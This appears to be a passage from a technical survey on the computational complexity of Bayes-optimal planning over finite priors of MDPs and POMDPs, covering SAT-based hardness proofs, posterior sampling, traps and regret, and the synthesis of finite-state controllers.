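1. The state is a pair $(k,s)$. The number $k$ counts the variables set so far, and the flag $s$ is 1 if one of those settings has made $C_i$ true and 0 otherwise. The agent sees both.
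2. The agent starts in $(0,0)$ and sets the variables in order, one per step, to true or false.
3. After the last variable, the state never changes again. The agent receives reward 1 at every later step if the flag is 1, and reward 0 at every later step if it is 0.

An agent that knows the hypothesis can simply pick any literal in $C_i$, set its variable to make the literal true, and then earn 1 per step forever. We now give the agent a uniform prior over the $m$ hypotheses and measure a policy by its long-run average reward per step, so the time spent setting variables doesn't count.

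The flag carries information about which clause is the real one, but the agent can't profit from it. While the flag stays at 0, the agent's observations are the same under every remaining hypothesis, so a deterministic policy makes one fixed sequence of choices. That sequence is a single assignment. Once the flag turns to 1, the reward is secure and later choices don't matter. Under hypothesis $\mu_i$, the agent therefore earns 1 per step exactly when its assignment makes $C_i$ true, and the Bayes-optimal value is the largest fraction of clauses that can be true together:

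$$\max_\pi\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m V_{\mu_i}(\pi)\;=\;\max_{x}\ \frac{\text{number of clauses true under } x}{m}.$$

The smallest unsatisfiable formula of this form has three variables and all eight possible clauses, from "$x$ or $y$ or $z$" to "not $x$ or not $y$ or not $z$". Every assignment makes exactly one clause false, so every policy earns $7/8$. An agent that knew the clause would earn 1, so the Bayesian regret is $1/8$.

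Suppose the agent sets all three variables to true. Half of the clauses contain $x$, so half the time the flag turns on at once. If it doesn't, four hypotheses remain. If the flag is still off after the agent sets $y$, two remain, and if it is off after $z$, only "not $x$ or not $y$ or not $z$" is left. The agent now knows which environment it is in, but it has already made the last choice that could have turned the flag on.

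### What follows for planning and regret

The Bayes-optimal value is 1 if and only if the formula is satisfiable, so the value problem is NP-hard even for a prior over small, deterministic, fully visible environments. With 100 variables and 430 clauses, the tables for all the hypotheses have 173,720 entries in total and fit in a small file, but there are about $10^{30}$ possible assignments.

This argument gives only a weak result for approximation. Any assignment to an unsatisfiable formula leaves at least one clause false, so the formula's best value is at most $1-1/m$. This rules out fast algorithms whose error is always below $1/m$, but $1/m$ shrinks as the number of hypotheses grows.

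Johan Håstad's 1997 theorem on MAX-3SAT gives a constant margin. MAX-3SAT is the problem of finding an assignment that satisfies as many three-literal clauses as possible. For every $\delta>0$, it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which no assignment satisfies more than a fraction $7/8+\delta$ of the clauses.

Suppose a deterministic polynomial-time agent always came within 0.12 of the Bayes-optimal value. We could run it against each of the $m$ hypotheses and average the results. For a satisfiable formula, the average would be at least 0.88. For a formula of the other type, with $\delta=0.004$, it would be at most 0.879. We could then distinguish the two types in polynomial time, which is an NP-hard problem, so no such agent exists unless P = NP.

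An agent that flips a coin for every variable makes each clause true with probability $7/8$, because the clause's three literals are all false with probability $1/8$. No fast algorithm can do noticeably better than this random choice in the worst case.

Repeating the game widens the margin, as it did for the chain of blind clause games. Each hypothesis is now a list of $r$ independently chosen clauses, one for each round, and failing any round leads to reward 0 forever. If $f$ is the largest fraction of clauses that can be true together, the best value is $f^r$. With 35 rounds, the best value is either 1 or less than 0.01, and a fast algorithm can't guarantee one per cent of the optimum. The prior now has $m^{35}$ hypotheses, which is polynomial in $m$, as the theory requires, but far too many for any real computer to list.

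The same example shows that it is hard to determine whether a prior allows an agent to learn safely. An agent that knows which hypothesis is true always earns 1, so the smallest possible regret is 1 minus the largest fraction of clauses that can be true at once. Deciding whether any policy has zero long-run regret is therefore NP-hard. Håstad's theorem implies that it is also NP-hard to distinguish priors where the smallest regret is zero from priors where it is almost $1/8$.

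### Deterministic hypotheses have short policies

For deterministic hypotheses, the value problem is also in NP because an optimal policy has a short description. A deterministic policy follows a single path under a deterministic hypothesis with a known starting state. With $m$ hypotheses, at most $m$ histories can occur at any step, so over a horizon $H$ the policy needs at most $mH$ entries. An algorithm can verify a proposed policy by simulating it once per hypothesis and averaging the rewards. For the formula with 430 clauses and a horizon of 101 steps, a policy needs at most 43,430 entries.

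Bovy and colleagues reach the same conclusion by using the fact that a random draw from a list of deterministic POMDPs is itself a deterministic POMDP with a random starting state, and the value problem for deterministic POMDPs is in NP. They use the same closure property to prove that the version in which an adversary picks the environment is also NP-complete.

If the agent sees the state, an optimal policy has a short description even without a time limit. The visible state and the set of hypotheses not yet ruled out fully describe the agent's situation. Until an observation splits that set, an optimal policy either visits new states or loops forever. The set can split at most $m-1$ times, so about $2m|S|$ entries are enough. When the environments have hidden states of their own, the known bound is much worse. *Purely Epistemic Markov Decision Processes* (Sabbadin, Lang and Ravoanjanahary,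 2007) gives it as $(1+|S|)^{|S|}$ for deterministic POMDPs with an infinite horizon.

Under this description, the problem is easy when there are few hypotheses. Dynamic programming can fill in a table with one entry for each visible state and each set of remaining hypotheses, $2^m|S|$ entries in all. With ten deterministic hypotheses and 1,000 states, the table has about a million entries, which a computer can handle easily. The problem can be hard only when the number of hypotheses grows with the size of the problem. Brunskill argues that when the environment comes from a finite set of possible worlds, one can compute the Bayes-optimal policy efficiently in many domains. In Brunskill's experiments, this policy earned significantly more than a leading probably approximately correct (PAC) algorithm.

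### Noisy hypotheses

If the hypotheses can behave randomly, a single hypothesis can produce exponentially many histories, so counting paths no longer helps. Adding visible coin flips to the clause example, as in the reduction from quantified formulas, makes the value problem PSPACE-hard. The flag can stay visible because it still turns on only when the agent no longer needs the information.

Sabbadin and colleagues show that PSPACE-hardness does not require actions that change the hidden state. In a purely epistemic problem, such as medical diagnosis or the game Mastermind, the hidden state is fixed and the agent's actions are tests. Each test carries a penalty. The agent chooses when to stop, then receives a reward that depends on its final belief. For horizons no longer than the number of hidden states, the value problem is PSPACE-complete.

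The proof starts from a problem that Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed to be PSPACE-hard in 2003. In that problem, an agent may ask a limited number of questions about a hidden state. Each answer is drawn at random from those compatible with the state, and the agent earns a reward only if it ends up certain which state it is.

Rewards ordinarily depend on the state and the action, not on the agent's certainty. One can replace a reward for certainty by letting the agent name the hidden state and penalizing a wrong answer so heavily that naming it increases expected reward only when the agent is certain. The necessary penalty is exponentially large but has only polynomially many digits, so the tables stay small and the problem remains hard with ordinary rewards.

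With perfectly reliable tests, the epistemic problem drops to NP-complete. Sabbadin and colleagues illustrate why with six hidden states and three tests. Test $a$ separates state 1, state 6 and the group 2–5. Test $b$ separates 1–3 from 4–6, and test $c$ separates odd from even. Running $a$, then $c$ and $b$ if needed, always identifies the state. At every stage, the possible beliefs correspond to non-overlapping groups of states, so there are at most six beliefs. Repeating a reliable test adds no information, so no branch needs more tests than are available, and a policy takes space proportional to $|S||A|$.

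Sabbadin and colleagues also claim that in the reliable case no fast algorithm can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best value, but their argument doesn't establish this. It converts a set-cover problem with $n$ elements and $m$ sets into a testing problem where success adds $nm$ to the reward and each test subtracts 1. An agent that tries the sets in turn earns at least a fraction $1-1/n$ of the best value in that problem. The repeated clause game does rule out such guarantees for deterministic hypotheses, but its actions change the state, so it doesn't settle the question for pure testing.

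### A fixed environment and no time limit

Over an infinite horizon, a fixed environment makes a large difference. For POMDPs in general, no algorithm can estimate the best average reward even crudely. *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) studies MDPs with visible states where the real environment is drawn from a known prior over finitely many candidates. The agent maximises the probability of meeting a parity objective, in which each state has a number and a run succeeds if the highest number that recurs forever is even. Reaching a goal state, such as the reward-1 state in the clause example, is a special case.

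Bordais and Raskin give a recursive algorithm that approximates the best success probability to any precision. Given a threshold $\alpha$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, it returns yes if the best probability is at least $\alpha$ and no if it is at most $\alpha-\varepsilon$. Between these values, it may return either answer.

1. If only one environment remains possible, solve it as an ordinary MDP.
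2. If some environment has become very improbable, drop it and start again with the others. Dropping an environment of probability $p$ changes the best value by at most $p$.
3. Otherwise, find the states and actions where the remaining environments behave differently. For each possible next state, update the belief and repeat the procedure. Wherever the environments behave alike, treat them as a single MDP.
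4. After a set number of informative transitions, drop the least probable environment anyway. By then the chance that every environment is still plausible is tiny.

The running example is a card game. A deck holds two copies of one card and one copy of another, and the player can draw with replacement as many times as they like before guessing which card has two copies. The odds start even, and each draw doubles the odds in favour of the card drawn. Once one card leads by ten draws, the odds are 1,024 to 1, and ignoring the less likely deck changes the value by less than 0.001.

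The algorithm needs only polynomial memory if the transition probabilities are written in unary, so that a probability of $1/1000$ takes about a thousand symbols. If they are written in binary, the bound rises to exponential memory, because a short input can then describe two environments that differ by a tiny amount, and the agent needs exponentially many observations to tell them apart.

Bordais and Raskin also prove that no polynomial-time algorithm solves the approximation problem unless P = NP, even with two environments and probabilities written in unary. For deterministic hypotheses, by contrast, the subset table gives a polynomial-time algorithm for any fixed number of them. Deciding whether the agent can succeed with probability 1, or arbitrarily close to it, is PSPACE-complete, but takes polynomial time when the number of environments is fixed.

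In these problems, the entropy of the agent's belief, a measure of its uncertainty, never increases on average, though a single observation can raise it. Bordais and Raskin, who describe the entropy as never increasing, attribute the problems' better behaviour to this property. In the card game, suppose the agent gives probability $3/4$ to the second card being doubled, so its entropy is 0.811 bits. Drawing the first card lowers that probability to $3/5$ and raises the entropy to 0.971 bits, while drawing the second card raises the probability to $6/7$ and lowers the entropy to 0.592 bits. The average entropy after a draw, weighted by the chance of each card, is 0.750 bits. In a general POMDP even the average can rise, because the hidden state may move at random while the agent learns nothing about it. Bordais and Raskin show that any POMDP whose belief entropy never increases can be converted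 into a prior over visible MDPs, although the conversion can make it exponentially larger.

The best success probability an agent can guarantee in the worst case, when an adversary picks the environment, equals the lowest Bayes-optimal value under any prior. For the eight-clause formula, for example, no policy earns more than $7/8$ under the uniform prior, and an agent that sets its variables by coin flips earns $7/8$ on average whichever clause the adversary picks.

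### Adding a reset

The clause example is hard to approximate because the agent gets only one attempt. If we add a third action, available in every state, that returns the agent to $(0,0)$ without changing the hypothesis, the agent can try an assignment, look at the reward, and start over if the reward is 0.

Two attempts are always enough. The agent first sets every variable to true. If that fails, all three literals in the real clause are negated, so setting every variable to false must succeed. The agent only has to satisfy the clause it actually faces, so it never needs a single assignment that satisfies all the clauses.

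To measure the cost of the failed attempt, let the value be the discounted reward $(1-\gamma)\sum_t\gamma^t r_t$, which is scaled so that a constant reward of 1 is worth 1. An informed agent earns nothing for the first $n$ steps and 1 per step afterward, for a value of $\gamma^n$. An agent that fails once spends $n+1$ more steps on the reset and the second attempt. Its loss is

$$\gamma^n-\gamma^{2n+1}=\gamma^n\big(1-\gamma^{n+1}\big)\le (n+1)(1-\gamma),$$

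which goes to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. For the eight-clause formula and $\gamma=0.99$, the average loss is about 0.005, and for $\gamma=0.999$ it is about 0.0005. Without the reset, the corresponding losses are 0.121 and 0.125.

Finding the exact Bayes-optimal policy remains NP-hard. A policy has value $\gamma^n$ only if its first attempt succeeds under every hypothesis, which requires a satisfying assignment. The reset makes the exact optimum less important, because a simple policy is almost as good for a patient agent.

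### Posterior sampling

Trial and error works well beyond this example. Posterior sampling, also known as Thompson sampling, is a general method for it:

1. draw one hypothesis at random from the current posterior;
2. compute an optimal policy for that hypothesis, as if it were certainly true;
3. follow the policy for a while, update the posterior, and draw again.

Strens (2000) illustrates the idea with two actions whose rewards are unknown. The agent samples both rewards from its posterior and takes the action with the higher sampled reward. It sometimes tries an action that still has a fair chance of being the best, so it explores without having to plan its exploration.

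Every step is fast when the hypotheses are a list of MDPs. Updating the posterior takes one multiplication per hypothesis and a rescaling, and planning involves only a single MDP. The agent never has to find one policy that does well across the whole prior, which is what makes Bayes-optimal planning hard.

In the clause example with resets, suppose the agent keeps each draw until its attempt is over. If an attempt fails, the clause the agent drew can't be the real one, because the attempt would have satisfied that clause. Every failure eliminates at least one hypothesis, so there are at most $m-1$ failures. Each takes $n+1$ steps, so the total loss is at most $(m-1)(n+1)(1-\gamma)$. This bound also vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but it is much looser than the one for the two-attempt policy.

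The time between draws matters when the environment has no natural episodes. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) has the agent follow each policy for one effective horizon, which is long enough to contain most of the discounted reward. *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments* (2022) has the agent draw a new policy at each step with a fixed probability $p$ and plan with discount factor $1-p$. With $p=0.01$, a policy lasts 100 steps on average.

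Guarantees for posterior sampling usually bound its regret. *Entropic Regret I* derives such a bound for deterministic MDPs without resets, assuming there are no traps, which are irreversible transitions that permanently lower the best achievable long-run reward. The bound depends on the prior's entropy and a measure of the hypotheses' complexity, whereas an earlier bound in the same line of work grew as a power of the number of hypotheses. A prior can include very many improbable hypotheses and still have low entropy, so the new bound can be much tighter.

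### Why traps matter

Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per step as long as it stays in a room with one closed door. With probability 0.99 the door leads to a place where the reward is 0 forever, and with probability 0.01 it leads to one where the reward is 1 forever. Nothing in the room indicates where the door leads. Opening it yields 0.01 per step on average, so the Bayes-optimal policy is to stay.

A posterior-sampling agent also stays most of the time, but each draw has a 1% chance of selecting the hypothesis that the door is good, in which case the agent opens it. Staying provides no evidence, so this chance never falls. After 500 draws the agent has opened the door with probability 0.993, and opening it almost always turns out badly. The method relies on mistakes doing little harm, and it ignores how bad the drawn policy would be under the other hypotheses.

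*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* proves that the expected value of posterior sampling converges to that of an optimal policy in a very wide class of environments, including ones with traps. This is compatible with the door example because the comparison starts from the agent's current situation. Behind the bad door every policy earns 0, so whatever the agent does there is optimal. To derive a regret guarantee from this convergence, the paper also assumes recoverability, meaning that the agent can make up for earlier mistakes.

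Vanessa Kosoy calls a computation weakly feasible if it takes time polynomial in the number of states, actions and hypotheses, all listed explicitly. The feasibility is only weak because a realistic prior covers far more environments than anyone could list. Without traps, near-optimal behaviour is weakly feasible, because posterior sampling is fast for an explicit list of MDPs and its loss relative to the Bayes-optimal policy vanishes as the discount factor approaches 1.

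With traps, the original clause example shows that no weakly feasible algorithm can guarantee this unless P = NP. Kosoy's reported limit on accuracy is at least of order one over the number of hypotheses, the same order as the elementary $1/m$ margin. On its own, this limit would allow fast algorithms to become nearly perfect as the number of hypotheses grows. Håstad's theorem rules this out, because the loss can stay close to $1/8$ however many hypotheses there are and however patient the agent is.

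This hardness result is compatible with some positive results that seem to contradict it. *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time* presents a fast algorithm that, with high probability, performs almost as well as the Bayes-optimal policy after a polynomial number of steps. In the clause example, however, the agent's outcome depends entirely on its first $n$ steps, so a guarantee that begins after them doesn't rule out a bad assignment.

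Whether a prior contains traps also depends on how one divides it into hypotheses. Suppose that one action leads to permanent reward 1 with probability 0.7 and to permanent reward 0 otherwise, while the only alternative leads to each outcome with probability 0.5. If this is a single random environment, the first action is optimal and has zero regret. If the prior instead contains two hypotheses, each of which fixes the outcome of the first action, the same action may be a trap and has positive regret. The Bayes-optimal policy is the same in both cases. One could likewise describe the whole clause example as a single POMDP whose optimal policy has no regret, but that policy would be just as hard to find.

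An agent that faces traps can also get help from an external advisor. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, notes that most known regret bounds either divide experience into episodes or assume that traps are absent, and proves a bound that does neither. The agent uses a version of posterior sampling, with an added procedure for deciding when to delegate an action to the advisor. The designer must set the algorithm's parameters for a particular discount factor, so the bound applies to a time scale chosen in advance.

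## What restricting the agent to a finite-state controller does to the complexity

Posterior sampling makes planning feasible by no longer aiming for the Bayes-optimal policy. Limiting the agent's memory also sets a less ambitious goal, which is to find the best finite-state controller of a given size.

A policy for a problem with hidden state may need a separate entry for every history. A deterministic controller with $k$ memory states and $|Z|$ possible observations needs only $k|Z|$ entries, each specifying an action and the next memory state. With 10 memory states and 20 observations, it needs 200 entries, regardless of the horizon's length.

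A table this short can serve as a proof that some controller achieves a given value. Over a finite horizon, a checker steps through the episode and updates the probability of every pair of hidden state and memory state. Over an infinite discounted horizon, the checker solves a system of linear equations. Both checks take polynomial time, so the value problem for deterministic controllers of polynomial size is in NP. Without the limit on memory, the problem is PSPACE-complete for finite horizons and undecidable for infinite ones.

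The limit on memory states has to be polynomial to reduce the complexity. With exponentially many states, a controller can store the whole history of a finite episode, and the problem is PSPACE-hard again. Under the restriction, the goal is only to find the best controller of a given size, which may earn much less reward than the Bayes-optimal policy.

### The product construction

Most results about controllers rest on a construction that moves the agent's memory into the environment. Given a POMDP and a set $Q$ of $k$ memory states, build a new POMDP with states $S\times Q$, actions $A\times Q$ and observations $Z\times Q$. An action $(a,q')$ performs $a$ and sets the memory to $q'$:

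$$T'\big((s,q),(a,q'),(s',q'')\big)=\begin{cases}T(s,a,s') & \text{if } q''=q'\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In state $(s,q)$ the agent observes $(z,q)$ with probability $O(s,z)$, and its reward is $R(s,a)$ as before. A memoryless deterministic policy in the new problem assigns an action and a next memory state to each pair of observation and current memory state. A deterministic controller in the original problem does the same, so the two have equal value. Any method for finding memoryless policies can therefore also find controllers. If the environment has 100 hidden states and the controller has 5 memory states, the new problem has 500 states.

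Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2017) point out in *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis* that randomised controllers match policies in the product only if the memory update may depend on the action the controller has just drawn. A policy in the product draws the action and the next memory state together, so it can correlate them, which a controller that draws them separately can't do.

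The construction also works for time-dependent controllers, which have $kH|Z|$ entries. For these, the planner can ignore randomised rules. Each entry belongs to one time step, so the agent uses it at most once in any run. If we hold all the other entries fixed, the expected reward is therefore linear in that entry's probabilities and reaches its maximum when one option has probability 1. So the planner can make the entries deterministic one after another without lowering the value. Bovy and colleagues conclude that the value problem for time-dependent controllers is NP-complete, whether or not the controllers may randomise.

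### Why the problem stays NP-hard

Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best deterministic memoryless policy is NP-hard. *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies* (Meuleau, Kim and colleagues, 2013, first presented in 1999) extended this result to deterministic controllers of a given size, possibly with extra constraints on their structure. The theorem is correct because memoryless policies are a special case of these constrained controllers. But the paper's proof sketch uses the product construction, which shows only that searching for controllers is no harder than searching for memoryless policies.

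The clause example proves hardness for controllers of every memory size. The agent there sees which variable comes next, so a memoryless policy can carry out any assignment, and the best memoryless policy is already Bayes-optimal. Randomising doesn't improve the best value either, because the agent sets each variable only once. Since the best value is the same for every controller size, the earlier limit on how close a fast algorithm can get to it applies to all of them.

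Limiting memory can even make an easy problem hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, by Vlassis, Littman and Barber, reports that finding the best small deterministic controller is NP-hard even in a fully observed environment, where unrestricted planning takes polynomial time. These controllers are Moore machines, so one with $k$ memory states can use at most $k$ different actions. If each state of the environment has its own list of actions that work there, the planner has to choose $k$ actions that include at least one from every list. This is the hitting-set problem, which is NP-complete.

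### Randomised controllers and square roots

A stationary controller, unlike a time-dependent one, follows the same rules at every step. It can use the same rule many times in one run, so its value is no longer linear in that rule's probabilities, and a randomised controller can outperform every deterministic one of the same size. The planner then has to search a continuous space of probabilities.

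Vlassis and colleagues study the simplest case, a controller that receives no observations, has no memory and draws its action from the same distribution at every step. A deterministic controller of this kind repeats one action forever, so the planner can find the best action by trying each one. If the controller may randomise, finding the best distribution is NP-hard.

The proof uses independent sets. An independent set in a graph is a set of vertices that share no edges, and deciding whether a graph has one of a given size is NP-complete, even if every vertex has exactly three neighbours. In the planning problem built from the graph, each action names a vertex. The agent pays a cost of 1 whenever it names the same vertex as on the previous step or one of its neighbours. If it names vertex $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, its expected cost per step after the first is

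$$\sum_i \pi_i\Big(\pi_i+\sum_{j\text{ next to }i}\pi_j\Big).$$

Theodore Motzkin and Ernst Straus proved in 1965 that the minimum of this expression is $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the size of the largest independent set. The agent achieves this minimum by spreading its choices evenly over such a set. For the corners of a cube, $\alpha$ is 4. An agent that always names the same corner has an average loss of 1 per step. The loss falls to $\frac12$ if the agent names all eight corners at random, and to $\frac14$ if it uses only four corners with no edges between them. A planner that could find the distribution with the lowest average loss could also find the size of the largest independent set.

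The value problem for these controllers is in PSPACE, because one can write it as a system of polynomial inequalities. Placing it in NP would be difficult, because Vlassis and colleagues prove that it is at least as hard as the square-root-sum problem, which asks whether $\sqrt{c_1}+\cdots+\sqrt{c_n}\le d$ for given integers. Computing the roots to enough digits always answers the question unless the two sides are equal, but nobody has proved that polynomially many digits are enough. Computer scientists have known about this difficulty since the 1970s and still don't know whether the square-root-sum problem is in NP.

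Square roots appear even in very small planning problems. Suppose that an agent starts in one of two rooms with equal probability and can't tell which. Each step costs 1 in the first room and 2 in the second. The first action opens the exit of the first room, the second action opens the exit of the second, and the wrong action does nothing. With a discount factor of 0.8, the best blind controller chooses the first action with probability

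$$\frac{6\sqrt2-7}{4}\approx0.371.$$

This number is irrational, so no table of fractions describes the optimal controller exactly. Fractions can approximate the controller as closely as one likes, but they may need very many digits if the threshold $B$ is extremely close to the optimal value.

Vlassis and colleagues also identify an easy special case, in which every action is as likely to move the environment from one state to another as to move it back, and each state's reward is proportional to the probability of starting there. The value is then a convex function of the action probabilities, so some policy that always takes the same action is optimal, and the planner can find it by trying each action.

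### Controllers as polynomial equations

Work on parametric Markov chains established the exact complexity of randomised controllers. In such a chain, some transition probabilities depend on unknowns, as in $x$ and $1-x$. The synthesis problem is to decide whether some values of the unknowns make the chain reach a target state with at least a given probability.

Junges, Jansen and colleagues showed that this problem and the search for a randomised controller are equally hard. A POMDP can be turned into a parametric chain whose states pair a hidden state with a memory state, and whose unknowns are the probabilities with which the controller picks its actions and memory updates. Hidden states with the same observation share the same unknowns, because the controller can't treat them differently. Each choice of values for the unknowns defines a controller. Conversely, a chain whose unknown transitions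 all have probability $x$ or $1-x$ for some unknown $x$ describes a memoryless policy in a POMDP with one observation for each unknown.

Junges, Katoen and colleagues (2020), in *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the synthesis problem is ∃ℝ-complete. Polynomials come in because the probabilities of consecutive transitions multiply and those of alternative routes add up, so the probability of reaching the target in a chain without loops is a polynomial in the unknowns. A probability can't be negative, but one can rewrite negative terms, for example as

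$$-xy=(1-x)y+(1-y)-1.$$

After some rescaling, a polynomial inequality becomes a question about the probability of reaching a target.

For example, suppose that a hidden coin flip selects one of two tests, and the agent sees the same observation at every step. In the first test, the agent wins as soon as it goes right and loses if it goes left four times in a row. In the second, it loses as soon as it goes right and wins if it goes left twice in a row. A memoryless controller that goes left with probability $x$ wins with probability

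$$\tfrac12(1-x^4)+\tfrac12x^2,$$

which is never more than $\frac58$ and equals $\frac58$ only when $x=1/\sqrt2$. So a memoryless controller can win with probability at least $\frac58$, but only by using an irrational number. In this case "the positive solution of $2x^2=1$" would do as a short proof. When hundreds of unknowns depend on each other, nobody knows how to guarantee a description that is both short and easy to check.

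A strict threshold leaves the agent some room in choosing $x$. For example, $x=0.7$ wins the two-test game with probability above 0.62. For strict thresholds, Junges and colleagues prove only that the synthesis problem is NP-hard, and its exact complexity is unclear. *On the Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2019), an earlier version of the same work, already listed strict thresholds separately.

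These theorems about the probability of reaching a goal extend to discounted reward. Schaefer and colleagues list the synthesis problem as ∃ℝ-complete even for chains without loops and a threshold of $\frac12$. One can add waiting steps to such a chain until every successful run takes the same number of steps $L$. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, the discounted value is the success probability times $\gamma^L$, so the threshold becomes $\gamma^L/2$. The exact discounted value problem for randomised memoryless policies with observations is therefore ∃ℝ-complete too.

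It is easier to decide whether an agent can reach its goal with probability 1, because that depends only on which of the controller's probabilities are 0, which are 1 and which lie in between. A list of these is a short proof, so the problem is in NP. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* extends this result to whether controllers with a constant number of memory states can get arbitrarily close to certainty. Deciding whether the agent can reach the goal with any positive probability takes only polynomial time, because if any controller can do it, one that gives every action some chance can too.

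### When the restriction gives a fast algorithm

A deterministic controller has $k|Z|$ entries, with $k|A|$ options for each, so there are

$$(k|A|)^{k|Z|}$$

controllers with $k$ memory states. With two actions and two observations, that is 256 controllers for two memory states, 46,656 for three and 16,777,216 for four. These numbers don't depend on the number of hidden states. If memory, actions and observations are all bounded by constants, a planner can evaluate every controller and keep the best, in time polynomial in the size of the environment.

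However, the constants grow quickly with the number of memory states. If evaluating one controller takes a second, checking all the controllers with three memory states takes 13 hours, and checking all those with four takes more than six months.

Randomised controllers also allow a polynomial-time algorithm under these bounds, because the number of unknowns is then constant and algorithms for polynomial inequalities run in polynomial time when the number of variables is fixed. However, the exponent in the running time grows with the number of unknowns, and even two memory states, two actions and two observations give 12. Each of the four entries contributes three unknowns, since it assigns probabilities to four options and these must sum to 1.

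Removing any one of these bounds can bring the hardness back:

- With unlimited observations, the clause example is NP-hard for one memory state and two actions.
- With unlimited memory, the blind clause game is NP-hard for one observation and two actions, because a controller can use one memory state for each variable.
- With unlimited actions, the independent-set problem is NP-hard for one memory state and one observation, if the controller may randomise.

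Deterministic controllers don't need the bound on actions. If $k$ and $|Z|$ are constant, the number of controllers is a polynomial in $|A|$.

Bounding all three isn't enough for time-dependent controllers, however, because the number of entries grows with the horizon. The blind clause game is NP-hard for a time-dependent controller with one memory state, one observation and two actions.

### How more memory can make planning easier

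More memory can make planning easier, even though it gives the planner more controllers to search. In the two-test game, a deterministic controller with three memory states can count its steps, go left twice and then right, and win every time, so the planner no longer has to find an irrational probability.

Bovy and colleagues found a sharp version of this effect in worst-case planning over $n$ possible environments, for an agent that observes nothing and uses a time-dependent controller. Consider three environments that last two steps:

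- the first pays 1 if the agent goes left twice;
- the second pays 1 if its first move is right;
- the third pays 1 if its second move is right.

An agent with a single memory state has to randomise its two moves independently. If it goes left with probability $p$ and then with probability $q$, it guarantees itself the smallest of $pq$, $1-p$ and $1-q$. The best choice is $p=q=(\sqrt5-1)/2\approx0.618$, which guarantees about 0.382. With two memory states, the agent can flip a coin before the first move, remember the result, and go left twice or right twice. This guarantees $\frac12$, and no policy can guarantee more, because no pair of moves is rewarded in both of the first two environments.

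In general, the best policy for $n$ blind environments chooses at random among at most $n$ action sequences. A controller with $n$ memory states can carry out any such policy by drawing a sequence at the start and remembering which one it drew. The list of sequences is short, and a linear program finds the best probabilities for them, so the value problem is in NP. It is also NP-hard, because planning for a single blind environment is already NP-hard.

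A controller with fewer than $n$ memory states may be unable to store which sequence it drew, so some of its later choices have to be independent of its earlier ones. A mixture of two achievable lotteries may then not be achievable, so the set of achievable lotteries is no longer convex and linear programming no longer applies. Bovy and colleagues prove that for every fixed fraction $\alpha$ below 1, the value problem is ∃ℝ-complete if the agent is guaranteed only $\alpha n$ memory states. Even with 99 memory states for every 100 environments, the problem is therefore not in NP unless NP = ∃ℝ.

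This has been described as a trade-off between computation during planning and memory during deployment. The trade-off doesn't hold in general if the agent can observe something. The agent may then observe information that it must recall later to avoid a penalty. Storing this information uses up its memory, and the problem stays ∃ℝ-complete even with $n$ memory states. Whether more memory would be enough is an open question.

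This threshold disappears for a Bayesian agent, whose policy is evaluated under a known prior instead of in the worst case. Among controllers of a given size, some deterministic time-dependent one is then always optimal, so the value problem is NP-complete for every polynomial memory limit.

### How planners search for controllers

Because finding the best controller is NP-hard, planners either search cleverly through all of them or accept one that may not be the best.

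Meuleau and colleagues use branch and bound to search through all the controllers, filling in a controller's table one entry at a time. For each partial table, they compute an upper bound on its value by assuming that the agent can see the hidden state when it makes the remaining choices. If a complete controller found earlier is worth more than this bound, they discard every way of completing the partial table.

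They tested the method on mazes in which the agent sees only its orientation and the walls around it. The mazes had up to 989 states, with nine observations and four actions, and the agent needed four memory states to solve them. There are about $10^{24}$ controllers of that size, but the search found the best one in under six hours, even in the largest maze. The running time grew almost linearly with the number of maze states. It rises steeply with the size of the controller, however, so the method suits these mazes well because a very small controller can solve them.

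Gradient ascent works on randomised controllers. The planner computes how the value changes with each probability in the table, adjusts the probabilities slightly to increase the value, and repeats. This leads to a local optimum, which may be worse than the best controller. In a simpler test problem, Meuleau and colleagues found that gradient ascent was much slower than branch and bound and became numerically unstable as the number of states grew. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) still lists local optima and sensitivity to the chosen memory size among the main limitations of finite-state controllers, but exhaustive searches do not get stuck in local optima.

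Eric Hansen's policy iteration algorithm, from the late 1990s, doesn't fix the memory size in advance. It evaluates the current controller, uses a dynamic programming step to add, change or remove memory states, and stops when the controller is within a chosen distance of the optimal policy. The controller can grow very large along the way.

In *My Brain is Full* (2013, first presented in 1999), Lusena, Li and colleagues compared policy iteration with three search heuristics on ten test problems. On the larger problems, policy iteration either failed numerically or ran past a two-hour limit, and the researchers stopped one run after 40 hours. The heuristics were much faster, but they solved a finite-horizon version of each problem, so the comparison isn't exact.

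The heuristics were also more likely to find an optimal policy when they had more memory states than the policy needed. A likely reason is that a larger controller can represent the same behaviour in many ways, so the search can reach that behaviour by more paths and is less likely to get stuck. This finding resembles the threshold result of Bovy and colleagues, but it is experimental and concerns particular algorithms and problems.

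More recent methods use techniques from program verification. Junges, Jansen and colleagues applied tools for parametric Markov chains to standard POMDP benchmarks and reported performance comparable to that of established solvers, often with only a small amount of memory. *Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs* (2022) treats a controller as a small program with gaps and uses program synthesis to search the possible ways to fill them.

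*Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025) uses the fact that the problem is in NP. It applies the product construction so that it only has to look for a memoryless policy. A satisfiability solver searches over the discrete choices, and a probabilistic model checker, a program that computes exact probabilities in Markov chains, evaluates them. Satisfiability solvers can handle many large practical formulas despite their exponential worst case, and this approach lets planning benefit from that.

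*Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) uses machine learning to combine sampling with model checking. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) obtains controllers both for single POMDPs and for problems in which the true POMDP is unknown. Learning can suggest good controllers in environments too large for an exhaustive search, but it doesn't show that they are the best of their size.

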